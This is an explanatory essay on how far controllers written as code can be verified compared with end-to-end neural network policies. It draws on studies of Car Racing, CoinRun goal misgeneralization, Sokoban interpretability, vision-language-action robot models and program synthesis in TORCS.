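# How far controllers written as code can be verified, compared with end-to-end neural networks

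## Control policies, perception and what it means to check them

A control policy is the rule a machine uses to turn its observations into actions. A thermostat has a very short one, which switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. A driverless car or a steel mill needs a longer one, which engineers can produce in broadly two ways. They can write a program with named variables and explicit conditions, called a code policy (or, in research papers, usually a "programmatic policy"). Or they can train a neural network, a very large formula whose numerical weights a computer adjusts until the outputs are useful.

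Whoever is responsible for a machine will want to check its control policy before switching it on, and a policy written as code is supposed to be easier to check than a neural network. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) says that standard training methods produce opaque networks "that resist interpretation and verification", and proposes programs instead. Whether programs solve the problem depends on what checking means and how much of the machine the program covers.

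### A running example

Farama Foundation's *Car Racing* is a simulated driving task that researchers use to compare policies. Each episode has a new random track, and the car starts at rest in the middle of the road. At each step the policy receives a 96 by 96 pixel colour picture of the scene from above and returns values for steering, from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and for throttle and brake, each from 0 to 1. The simulator shows the speed as a small indicator under the picture. In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) passed the speed to their policies as a separate number. The score falls by 0.1 points every frame and rises by 1000/N points for each of the track's N tiles the car visits, so a car that completes the lap in 732 frames scores 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8.

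The car moves according to the three numbers, and its new position determines the next picture. The policy, the machine and its surroundings therefore form a closed loop. A small steering error at one step changes the policy's input at the next, so errors can add up or cancel out.

Driving from an image involves two jobs. Perception turns the pixels into a description of the scene, such as "the road's centre lies 12 pixels to the right". Decision logic turns that description into an action, such as "steer right by 0.3". The interface is the set of named quantities passed from perception to decision logic. An end-to-end network does both jobs, mapping pixels to actions without a specified interface.

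Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train such a network. The policy acts, the simulator returns a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that it earns more reward. When the policy is a neural network with several layers, the method is called deep reinforcement learning. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a standard algorithm for this, and *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) listed it among the state-of-the-art methods. *Code to Control* (2026) still uses PPO as the baseline for its programs, on six Atari games.

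During training, PPO has the network output probabilities over actions rather than a single action. It runs the policy for a while and works out for each action an advantage A, meaning how much better things went than a running estimate had predicted. It then raises the probability of actions with positive A and lowers the others. If r is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises the average of min(r·A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A), where "clip" cuts r off at the two limits. The effect is that an update earns nothing extra for making a good action more than 20 percent likelier, which keeps one lucky batch of experience from wrecking the policy. (The 20 percent is the setting that Hu and colleagues used.)

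Their Car Racing network takes in the current picture, the previous picture, the speed and the last action, a total of 55,300 numbers. Three convolutional layers, with 32, 64 and 64 filters, reduce each picture to 4,096 numbers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. The numbers from both pictures, plus the speed and the last action, then enter a dense layer of 512 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of all 8,196 inputs and outputs the result, or zero if the sum is negative. Two further dense layers convert those 512 numbers into steering, throttle and brake, while a parallel branch produces the running estimate that PPO needs only during training. The network has 4,536,484 parameters, about 4.2 million of them in the 512-unit layer, and none is labelled with a meaning such as "distance to the kerb".

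Averaged over five training runs, the network covered 99.2 percent of the track on the four training tracks and 94.5 percent on ten test tracks. Hu and colleagues also found a program of a few dozen lines with comparable scores on the same task.

### Four meanings of "verifiable"

When someone calls a policy verifiable, they may mean that a person can read it, that a person can predict what it will do, that tests have found no failure, or that a proof covers every input. Policies meet some of these standards but not others more often than the literature suggests.

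Reading a policy is the weakest of these checks. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) print a complete policy for Mountain Car, a task in which a car with a weak engine must rock its way out of a valley. The policy computes three weighted sums of position and velocity, the first being 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575, and picks the action with the largest sum. A reader who knows school algebra can follow every operation without being able to tell whether the car gets up the hill. The form of a policy also doesn't guarantee that it is readable. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* points out that a person may be unable to work through a very deep decision tree, yet manage a neural network with only a few hidden units. Kohler and colleagues find no agreed definition of interpretability.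 They distinguish the effort of tracing one action, which in a tree means following a single path, from the effort of reading the whole policy. They use computing time as a proxy for the first and file size as a proxy for the second.

A person can read a policy and still mispredict what it will do. The Car Racing program has a line that adds 0.05 to the throttle, with the comment "Gradual increase on straights". A reader would naturally expect the car to build up speed. But the program resets the throttle to zero at the start of every step, so once the car is rolling, the throttle stays at 0.05 on a straight. In a fairly sharp bend, with steering at 0.6, it is about 0.4. Hu and colleagues had 20 graduate students with computing backgrounds review the generated policies, and the students reported that they could understand the code and found the comments particularly helpful. To test whether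 the students could predict what the program would do, the study would have had to give them a speed and a bend and ask for the throttle.

Some studies test whether people can work out what a policy will do. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) scores people by how often the action they infer matches the output of a decision tree. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people traced what a tree, a list of rules and a simplified network would do in five situations each. They were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as clearer. When they were shown the full network afterwards, they said they would have given up. The best format also depends on the reader. Among the 231 participants in *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement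 Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), those with little computing experience predicted actions better from an edited text description than from a tree or a program.

All of these studies concern single actions. Predicting where a set of rules leads over time seems to be much harder. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people formal rules for a robot team playing capture the flag and asked whether every plan that obeys the rules would win. Participants averaged 45 percent correct, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing among the three possible answers. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right, and presenting the rules as English text or as a tree made no significant difference. The rules were constraints on plans rather than policies, so the result applies only loosely to policies. Still, papers routinely describe formal rules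 of this kind as interpretable, and of 25 such papers that Siu and colleagues checked, none had tested its rules on people other than its authors.

Testing checks a controller by running it rather than relying on a person to read its code. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, had a language model write controllers that decide how much thinner a steel mill should roll a hot slab at each pass. One of their requirements is that a thicker slab should get a larger reduction. They ran the best controller on 207 inputs and found no failure. Yet with a target of 5 mm, the controller takes 2.0 mm off a slab of 7.00 mm and only 0.7 mm off one of 7.05 mm, which violates this requirement. A clean run of this size establishes little, because 200 random trials without a failure are still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high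 as about 1.5 percent.

For policies that work from pixels the gap is wider, because the number of possible 96 by 96 colour pictures has more than 66,000 digits. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), autonomous systems are often too complex for a proof, so engineers usually treat the whole system as a black box in a simulator and search for disturbances that make it fail. A deliberate search finds more failures than random trials do, but finding none proves nothing about the inputs that weren't tested.

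A proof does cover those inputs, within limits that someone has to write down. It needs a specification, a precise statement of what the policy must always or never do. In words, one might require of a road car: "whenever the estimated distance to the obstacle ahead is less than the stopping distance, brake fully." As a formula, with d for the estimated distance in metres, v for the speed in metres per second and a for the deceleration the brakes can deliver:

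> for every d from 0 to 200 and every v from 0 to 40: if d < v²/(2a), then brake(d, v) = 1

Verification means proving that such a statement holds for every input in the stated range. An engineer can do this with an SMT solver, a program such as Z3 that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together. The engineer gives the solver the policy and the negation of the specification. If no values of d and v in the range satisfy both, the policy meets the specification everywhere in the range. If some do, the solver returns them as a counterexample.

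Suppose the code reads "if d < 20, brake = 1, otherwise 0", and a is 8. At 20 metres per second the stopping distance is 400/16 = 25 metres, so the solver might return d = 22, v = 20, where the obstacle is too close to stop for and the code does not brake. The rule is correct below about 17.9 metres per second, so tests run only at town speeds would never have exposed the error. Siboni and colleagues used Z3 in this way to prove, among other things, that their controllers never roll a slab thinner than its target (reduction ≤ thickness − target), for slabs of 5 to 110 mm and targets of 5 to 15 mm.

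Some writers conflate these meanings. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), on programs that schedule factory jobs, has a section headed "Policy Verification" that first notes that code policies allow formal proofs, then presents a plot of 20,000 sampled situation-action pairs in which the program's decisions form meaningful regions. The plot may be evidence that the program is readable, but it proves nothing about the inputs that weren't sampled. Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues are more careful in their textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, which treats the search for failures, formal methods and explainability as separate topics. Formal proof is also not limited to code, since, as Kohler and colleagues note, software exists for verifying neural networks as well as decision trees.

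### What the policy does and what then happens

The braking specification concerns only the policy. It relates two inputs to one output, so a solver can prove or disprove it without a model of tyres, cameras or roads. Passengers care about a property of the closed loop, namely that the car never hits anything, whichever permitted situation it starts from. To state that property, an engineer needs the true distance at every moment, a model of how the car moves when it brakes, and a model of how the estimated distance relates to the true one.

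A policy can satisfy the braking specification and the car can still crash. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second. If an obstacle is 24 metres away but perception reports 30, the specification does not require braking, so the policy can comply without braking. If the road is wet and the deceleration a is really 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 50 metres, so full braking at 25 metres comes too late.

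The specification can fail even with perfect perception and a dry road. Suppose the policy acts ten times a second and brakes only when the specification requires it. At 25.5 metres from the obstacle, it does not brake. By the next decision the car has moved 2 metres, so braking starts at 23.5 metres and the car hits the obstacle at nearly 5 metres per second. Proving the code correct would not reveal the flaw, because the code meets the specification, and the specification requires braking only once the distance is already too short.

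Siboni and colleagues' best steel mill controller provably respects the limits on how much it may take off in one pass. Those limits apply to the action it requests, but force and torque arise only when the mill carries out that action. Over 81 simulated jobs, the controller exceeded the equipment's force limit twice and its torque limit 11 times. A simple hand-written controller exceeded these limits four times in total.

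Verification becomes harder when a controller relies on a camera, because engineers can hardly process images without a neural network. Hu and colleagues are optimistic about hybrids, in which a trained network could process the images and pass its output to a program. They argue that the decision logic would stay fully transparent and verifiable even though perception is a black box. This is plausible for the decision logic alone, but it leaves open how much the car as a whole would benefit when only the decision logic is code.

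Some researchers and engineers would write the decision as code and use a network only for perception, so that people can read at least the decision and use tools to prove things about it. Others would use a network for the decision too and verify it with tools made for networks. Still others would train one network end to end, test the complete system as thoroughly as they can, and add a safety checker, a small separate program that can reject or replace the network's action.

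## Why a network from pixels to actions hides its decisions

If perception passes named quantities to the decision logic, an engineer can look up their values at the moment the car in Car Racing leaves the road at a bend. A log entry of "bend to the left in 40 pixels, steering 0" points to a fault in the decision logic, while "no bend ahead" points to a fault in perception. With an end-to-end network, the engineer has only a picture, three output numbers and thousands of unlabelled values in between.

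Engineers can record all of those values, but no unit of the network is assigned to represent whether it detected the bend. That information may be spread over hundreds of units, each of which also varies with the car's speed or the colour of the grass. Engineers therefore have to search for it in the recorded values.

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. They trained it with PPO on 64 by 64 pixel images until it failed only about one level in 200. They then traced some of its failures with attribution, a method that estimates how much each part of a hidden layer contributed to an output. In one failure, a moving enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw. The network has no memory, so it could not account for the saw while it was hidden, and the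 character drifted too far in mid-air to avoid the saw when it reappeared. At another moment, the network's estimate of success jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin.

So people can sometimes find out what a network detected. But these cases were hand-picked, and nearly everything people could interpret came from one of the network's five convolutional layers.

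### Training scores only the action

Nothing in PPO training encourages the network to locate the road before choosing a steering angle. The objective depends only on the probabilities of actions and the rewards that followed, so no term compares anything inside the network with the road's true position. A network that locates the road first earns the same reward as one that steers directly from a patch of green in the corner of the image, provided they steer alike on the training tracks.

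*Interpretable by Design* (Zakershahrak, 2025) tests what happens when a network is trained to answer questions about its environment as well as to choose actions. The environment is a deterministic grid with obstacles, ranging from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32 squares. The network has a shared trunk and separate output modules, one to choose actions and others to answer questions such as "which squares can be reached within a given number of steps?" and "how far is it to that square?" Zakershahrak trained it for control only, for questions only, or for both. The score for reachable squares is the number of squares in both the predicted and the true set, divided by the number in at least one of them, so 1 is perfect.

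| Training | Reachable squares | Average error in distance | Return from acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control only | 0.72 | 8.4 | 0.89 |
| Questions only | 0.99 | 1.2 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 2.1 | 0.82 |

Zakershahrak concludes that acting well and knowing the world need different internal representations. The evidence for this is indirect, because the results measure answers and returns rather than the representations themselves, and a network can be expected to do badly at a task it never trained for. The results do show that a network can earn a good return while answering questions about its surroundings poorly. Training for both recovers most of the answers with a modest loss of return, at least in small worlds where a program can compute the correct answers.

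Even then, a correct answer may have little to do with the action. The module that reports reachable squares and the module that picks a move share a trunk, but the move module does not take the reported answer as input. A robot could correctly report that the loading dock is out of reach and still set off towards it.

Rewarding only actions also means that two different goals earn the same reward if they produce the same behaviour. The best-known example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin is normally at the far right, next to a wall, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every training level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents (policies that learn by reinforcement) on these levels, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored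 the coin and ran to the end of the level.

They found the same pattern in other tasks. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, was offered a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. In a third game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, the agents collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worth nothing.

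In CoinRun, the network had no single goal. Langosco and colleagues found that the output that chooses actions had learned to move right, while the output that estimates future reward relied on a particular location.

Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original result and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with a coin anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports success with an algorithm that keeps learning in the changed levels without any further reward information. But developers have to suspect a shortcut before they can vary the training levels to prevent it. Langosco and colleagues exposed theirs by moving the coin, because the network had no readable line of code that would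 have revealed it earlier.

Coupling perception to action did not cause this shortcut, since a program selected only for its score might also run to the right. But that program would contain no variable for the coin, and a careful reader could notice the omission before anyone tested the program with the coin moved.

### An obstacle has no formula in pixels

The braking rule in the previous section began "for every d from 0 to 200 and every v from 0 to 40". Both ranges are easy to write down because d and v are numbers with a meaning. For a network that takes a 96 by 96 colour picture, the input is a list x of 27,648 brightness values, and the rule becomes:

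> for every x in S: brake(x) = 1

Here S is the set of all pictures in which an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance. It must include a lorry in fog, a child half hidden by a parked car and a fallen tree at dusk, but exclude a poster of a lorry. No known formula over brightness values separates the pictures that belong to S from those that don't. Engineers could let a second network decide what belongs to S, but a proof would then be about whatever that network classifies as an obstacle. They could instead use every picture that a simulator can draw with an obstacle in it, but the proof would then cover only the simulator's pictures.

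Sometimes the image doesn't contain the necessary information. In CoinRun, the buzzsaw was still there when the enemy hid it from view. A rule about all images that show a saw would not have applied to that frame, so the character would have died without the network violating the rule.

One might try to take the definition of an obstacle from the network itself. In a similar attempt, Hilton and colleagues had a computer adjust an image, starting from random noise, until it strongly activated a chosen part of the network. With networks trained on photographs, this can produce recognisable textures and objects. With the CoinRun network, it produced featureless clouds of colour everywhere beyond the first layer. Their explanation is that the game requires little visual ability, so the network can rely on small configurations of pixels that identify objects reliably within the game but give unpredictable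 results on other images. If so, the set of images the network treats as showing a saw overlaps with the human set within the game but diverges from it elsewhere.

Tools can prove narrower rules for some networks, such as a rule about every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph. These rules don't have to define "obstacle" because they start from a picture that a person has already labelled.

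### One change moves many behaviours

Engineers usually correct a fault in an end-to-end network by training it further, but it is hard to do this without also changing the network's output on other pictures. In a single unit, for example, the output on a picture x is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … over all the pixels. A training step that raises this output adds a small multiple of the picture itself to the weights, say 0.01·x₁ to w₁, 0.01·x₂ to w₂ and so on. The output on a different picture y then changes by 0.01·(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …). Because brightness values are never negative, this change is zero only if no pixel is lit in both pictures. Two frames from the same track share most of their lit pixels, so raising the output on one also raises it on the other. The arithmetic is more complicated in a network with many layers, but the network still uses the same weights for every picture.

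A network can learn in training to keep situations apart, so how much an edit for one situation damages behaviour in others has to be measured. Hilton and colleagues edited the CoinRun network's weights by hand to make it blind to one hazard at a time, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. Their edit against buzzsaws raised deaths by buzzsaw from 0.37 to 12.76 percent of levels and left the other causes of failure almost unchanged. Their edit against enemies moving left raised those deaths from 0.16 to 4.69 percent, but deaths from enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12 to 0.97 percent. Some of the rise in deaths from enemies moving right may be due to enemies that turn round.

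Neither edit was complete. When the researchers made the saws invisible in the game itself, the original network died by buzzsaw on 32.2 percent of levels, so the edit had removed well under half of its ability to avoid them. Repeating the procedure removed about half, but going beyond that began to harm the network's other abilities. The network evidently had other ways of detecting saws that the researchers had not found.

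Larger networks have both problems. Vision-language-action models are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and most of the new work on interpreting controllers concerns them. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) broke the internal activity of five such models down into features, patterns that tend to accompany a recognisable concept, and switched them off one by one. Depending on the model, 28 to 92 percent of the combinations of concept and task showed no effect, probably because other features carried the same information. But in most layers of the parts that generate movement in two of the models, switching off a feature lowered the robot's success rate by at least 50 percentage points in 40 percent or more of the combinations of feature and task. An engineer who changes one feature may therefore see no effect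 or may disable the robot, and has to run the robot to find out which.

### What researchers have read inside game-playing networks

Everything so far suggests that these networks are hard to read, but interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network's internal values represent, have made more progress than the phrase "black box" implies. In the better studies, they find a pattern in those values, change it, and check whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted.

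Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the maze networks that had learned to go to the top right corner. It had 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Each filter in such a layer produces a grid of values called a channel. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in those channels with values from another maze. The most likely move at a critical junction changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 percent when it was in the same place. Setting just one of 32,768 values to a high number often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze.

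Editing all 11 channels gave only partial control of the mouse. Moving the actual cheese redirected it more reliably, so the cheese must also affect the network's moves through other routes. This matches the buzzsaw result. The undiscovered routes rule out a guarantee such as "if these channels are silent, the mouse will not go for the cheese", which is false whenever one of those routes is active.

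Findings about one network also do not carry over neatly to the next. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, studies a smaller network that must collect keys and a gem in order. The same channels respond to all the targets, at different strengths, rather than separate channels responding to each. The agent normally took the blue key first 93 percent of the time, but adding one constant to every value in a layer made it take the green key first 94 percent of the time.

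The thesis also gives some evidence that a network can separate seeing from deciding without being designed to. The evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers trained to predict some fact from a layer's values. A probe on the third convolutional layer identified the current target with 99.3 percent accuracy. In a later layer, that accuracy fell to 76.8 percent, while accuracy for the direction of movement peaked at 67.3 percent, up from 63.6 percent in the third layer. The thesis describes two stages, first choosing the target and then navigating, but the small rise in accuracy for direction is only weak evidence of the second stage.

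The most complete account so far concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks are recurrent, meaning they keep an internal state from one step to the next. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for every square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, which looked like plans. To test whether the network acted on them, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route and altered the internal state to represent the long one. Altering the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 percent of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6 percent. Random alterations of similar size did so in 27.8 and 4.1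 percent.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces the plans of a Sokoban network to the weights that produce them. Individual channels in the network hold the plan. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Some weights extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets a wall, a negative value travels back along it and erases it, and when two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Erasing the contents of the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 percent. The researchers then used their account to multiply the path-extending weights by 1.4, and the network, which had trained on 10-by-10 boards, solved a 40-by-40 level.

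An explanation in terms of weights matters here because it applies to all inputs, as Taufeeque and colleagues point out, and a guarantee must do the same. But they call their work a partial reverse-engineering, and they left 21 of the 96 channels unlabelled because they could not work out what those channels do. To prove that the network never pushes a box into a dead corner, someone would have to show that the unlabelled channels can't override the rest. Nobody has shown this, even though the network is small and plays a board game.

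Predicting a network's behaviour from its internal values is easier than explaining that behaviour. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained a recurrent network to find food and avoid predators in a world of 96 by 96 squares, and could decode its future position with high accuracy at least 50 to 100 steps ahead. They take this as a sign of planning. It may be, but the evidence comes from decoding the network's internal values, not from changing them, and an agent with regular habits would also be predictable. They had also trained the network on the extra task of keeping track of its own position, which in effect labelled one of the quantities it computed.

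### Robot models

Vision-language-action models are far larger, with 450 million to 7 billion parameters in the five that Grant and colleagues studied, and they already control physical robot arms. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found internal directions that correspond to ideas such as speed. Amplifying these directions changed the behaviour of one model in simulation and another on a real arm. They write that methods for interpreting these models still "fall far short of classical robotics pipelines", which rely on explicit models of how the machine moves.

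Grant and colleagues tested whether a robot that puts the soup in the basket is responding to the soup and the basket or repeating a movement. They recorded a model's internal activity during one task and inserted it while the robot was looking at a different scene with a different instruction. If the model represented the task as "pick up the object", the robot should have reached for an object in the new scene. In 99.6 percent of 1,968 simulated episodes, the model π0.5 instead followed the path of the recorded task. On a real arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. With the recorded activity inserted, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed on empty air, or on the wrong block if one was there.

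This result should be read cautiously, because without the inserted activity the same arm did go to the displaced object, so the images were still having an effect earlier in the network. The inserted activity also came from the last stages before movement, where one might expect to find coordinates, and two of the other models followed the old path only 52 and 57 percent of the time. Still, the result would explain why such robots often fail when someone moves an object by a few centimetres, which is the same kind of failure as running right instead of going for the coin.

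Grant and colleagues also found that probes can mislead people who use them to inspect a model. A probe could identify the type of instruction from the models' internal values with more than 99 percent accuracy, yet in many scenes the instruction barely affected what the robot did. When told *not* to do a task, π0.5 did it in 96.7 percent of 30 trials. For an inspector, this is worse than finding nothing, because the probe would indicate that the network had registered the instruction even when it had little influence on the robot's movement.

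Interventions avoid that problem but are slow, so researchers sometimes approximate them. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared two methods on π0.5 and a model called GR00T N1.7. Activation patching runs the model with an altered instruction, restores the original values in one layer and measures how much the error in the predicted movement changes. Attribution patching estimates the same effect from gradients, with much less computation. The estimate's correlation with the real effect was 0.946 on GR00T but only 0.089 on π0.5, where it even had the wrong sign when the researchers swapped words such as "left" and "right". An auditor therefore can't assume that attribution patching will be accurate on one model because it was accurate on another.

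According to the study, neither model has a dedicated component for connecting words to things in the scene. Any such connection is spread through the network, in layers that differ between the two models. Changing "left" to "right" strongly affected the predicted movement. But the study compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so it showed that direction words affect the prediction, not that the robot interprets them correctly.

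Someone who has to approve a robot can use these studies mainly as warnings. Knowing that a model replays coordinates is a good reason to test it with displaced objects, but it doesn't prove that the arm will stop in every scene within a given range.

### Coupling or size

The missing interface between perception and decision may not be the only reason these networks are hard to read, and any percentage assigned to it would be a guess. A fair test would be to train the same network twice, once on pixels and once on named quantities, and compare how well people can read the two. None of these studies did that, but the Sokoban work comes fairly close.

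Bush and colleagues gave their network a symbolic board, with seven numbers for each square, instead of a picture, so most of the work of perception was already done. Its plans were still hidden, and finding them took trained probes and interventions. Taufeeque and colleagues gave colour images to a network of nearly the same design and could read plans directly from its channels. The symbolic input evidently didn't make the network's decisions legible. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the colour images have only one pixel per square and leave little to perceive. It is still fairly strong evidence that a network's decisions can be hidden even when it doesn't have to interpret camera images.

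A network's decisions are hard to interpret partly because of its size and partly because training mixes the roles of its neurons. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) fitted a decision tree to each neuron in deliberately small networks to see whether it corresponded to one recognisable behaviour. They point out that when several neurons jointly produce a behaviour, each one's response is hard to interpret, even if there are only a few neurons.

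Coupling perception and decision-making in one network makes the network bigger. Most of the Car Racing network's 4.5 million parameters are in the layer that takes in the processed pictures. If a separate perception system supplied ten named quantities instead, that layer would need only 5,632 parameters and the whole network would have fewer than 350,000, which is still far more than anyone can read.

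When the decision logic receives named inputs, an engineer can check the output of the perception system before a crash and can write the braking rule as a requirement. This is true whether the logic is ten lines of code or a network with a million weights. Combining perception and decision-making in one network accounts for nearly all of the difficulty in finding out what the machine saw and in stating a rule about it. It accounts for much less of the difficulty in following how a decision came about or in changing one behaviour without disturbing another, because a large network with named inputs would still have most of those two problems.

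## The case for writing the decision as code

Researchers who want to write the decision logic as code argue that a program is easier to follow and change than a large network with named inputs. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) proposed writing controllers as programs because people can interpret programs more easily than neural networks and existing software tools can prove properties of them. Hu and colleagues make the same case and add that neural policies are hard to debug.

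Suppose a car's decision logic contains the following rule for the distance d to an obstacle and the speed v:

> if d < v²/16 + 5, then brake = 1, otherwise brake = 0

A reader can see that the decision depends on distance and speed. The colour of the grass can affect the brake only by changing one of those two numbers. To make the car brake earlier, the engineer changes the 5 to a 10, without changing the steering rule. The engineer can test the rule without a camera, car or simulator by calling it with d = 22 and v = 20 and checking that the answer is 1. Because the rule is ordinary arithmetic, the engineer can also give the same text to an SMT solver.

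Hu and colleagues expect both people and automatic search to edit the code. An expert who finds a fault could rewrite the block responsible, then let the search improve the program further. Or the expert could describe the fault in English, such as "the car brakes too late on sharp turns", and have a language model change the code.

Verma and colleagues also expect code to help with learning, because a designer who restricts the program's form builds in some knowledge of good control and rules out many bad policies before the search begins.

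### A racing program that imitates a network

Verma and colleagues tested their approach mainly in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Their programs received 29 sensor readings, including engine speed (RPM) and the car's position relative to the middle of the road (TrackPos), and returned values for acceleration and steering. Because the simulator supplied these readings directly, the programs did not have to interpret images. The researchers named perceptual input as a natural next step.

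Each policy is a program in a small custom language that takes the history of each sensor as its input. The program can pick out a single reading, add up the last five, do arithmetic, compare numbers and choose between branches. Even a language this small allows far too many programs to search blindly, so a person supplies a sketch, which is a template with blanks. The sketch for TORCS allowed up to five nested "if" statements, with a PID controller at the end of each branch, and the search filled in the conditions and the numbers.

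A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller is a standard engineering device for holding a quantity at a target. Its output is a weighted sum of the current error, the accumulated recent errors and the reading's rate of change.

The search uses a trained network as a guide:

1. Train a neural network to drive by deep reinforcement learning, and record its sensor readings and actions over a lap.
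2. Generate a pool of short programs that fit the sketch, and tune their numbers so that their actions resemble the recorded ones. Run them in the simulator and keep the one that earns the most reward.
3. Drive a lap with the current program. For the situations it gets into, compute what the network would have done, and add these examples to the record.
4. Generate programs with a similar structure by removing parts of the current one and refilling them from the sketch, shortest first. Tune their numbers and keep the program closest to the network over the whole record.
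5. Measure the new program's reward, and repeat from step 3 until the reward stops improving.

"Closest" has an exact meaning here. If e(h) is the program's action after the history h, N(h) is the network's action and H is the set of recorded histories, the search minimises

> the sum, over all h in H, of ‖e(h) − N(h)‖

The researchers have the program imitate a network because the reward alone is a poor guide to improving the program. A small change to the code can raise or sharply lower the total reward over a lap, and the total does not show which action was responsible. The network provides a target for every action.

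Step 3 proved essential. A program that differs slightly from the network soon gets the car into positions the network never reached, such as pointing at a wall, and a record of the network's own laps doesn't show what to do there. When Verma and colleagues left out either this step or the sketch, the search reached its 12-hour limit without finding a program that could finish the race. Without the network, the search found a program that took 2 minutes 7 seconds per lap on the easier of two tracks, CG-Speedway-1, but none that could finish on the harder one, Aalborg.

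With all the parts in place, the program lapped CG-Speedway-1 in 61.6 seconds and Aalborg in 158.9, 13 and 45 percent slower than the network. On three simpler control tasks, the best programs also scored below the networks they imitated. But the program steered much more smoothly, and it did better when conditions changed. On four tracks that neither had seen in training, the program always finished, while the network always crashed after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres. When the researchers blocked the RPM and TrackPos sensors at random half of the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on CG-Speedway-1 before crashing, while the network drove 21.

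These results favour the program, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The program drove more slowly on the training tracks, and a slower car is easier to keep on an unfamiliar road. Verma and colleagues did not test a network that drove at the program's speed. They also gave the program PID controllers, which engineers have refined for decades, while the network had to learn everything by trial and error. The program's smoothness and robustness may come more from the PID controllers than from being written as code, and a network that adjusted a PID controller's settings might share them.

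The printed program for acceleration on Aalborg is short enough to give in full. In ordinary notation it amounts to this:

> target = 0.44 if TrackPos is between −0.001 and 0.001, otherwise 0.40
>
> acceleration = 3.97 × (target − RPM) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 × (previous RPM − RPM)

Engine speed (RPM) is scaled from 0 to 1. If it is steady at 0.35 and the car is away from the centre line, the error is 0.05 and the acceleration is about 0.20. If it has instead just risen from 0.345 to 0.35, the last term subtracts 0.24 and the throttle closes.

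The program for steering has the same form, with TrackPos as its only input. Together, the two programs use two of the 29 sensors, and neither sensor measures the road ahead. The car can therefore respond to a bend only after it has begun to drift from the middle of the road, which may be why it lost so much time on Aalborg. The first branch hardly matters. TrackPos is −1 at one edge of the road and 1 at the other, so on a road 10 metres wide the higher target applies only within half a centimetre of the centre line. A reader can learn all this from three lines of code, whereas it took many experiments to establish comparable facts about the maze and Sokoban networks.

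Verma and colleagues did not measure how readable their programs are. They wrote that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments" and relied on the programs being short. They used standard tools to prove two modest properties of the programs, which is more than many later papers have done.

### A language model as the programmer

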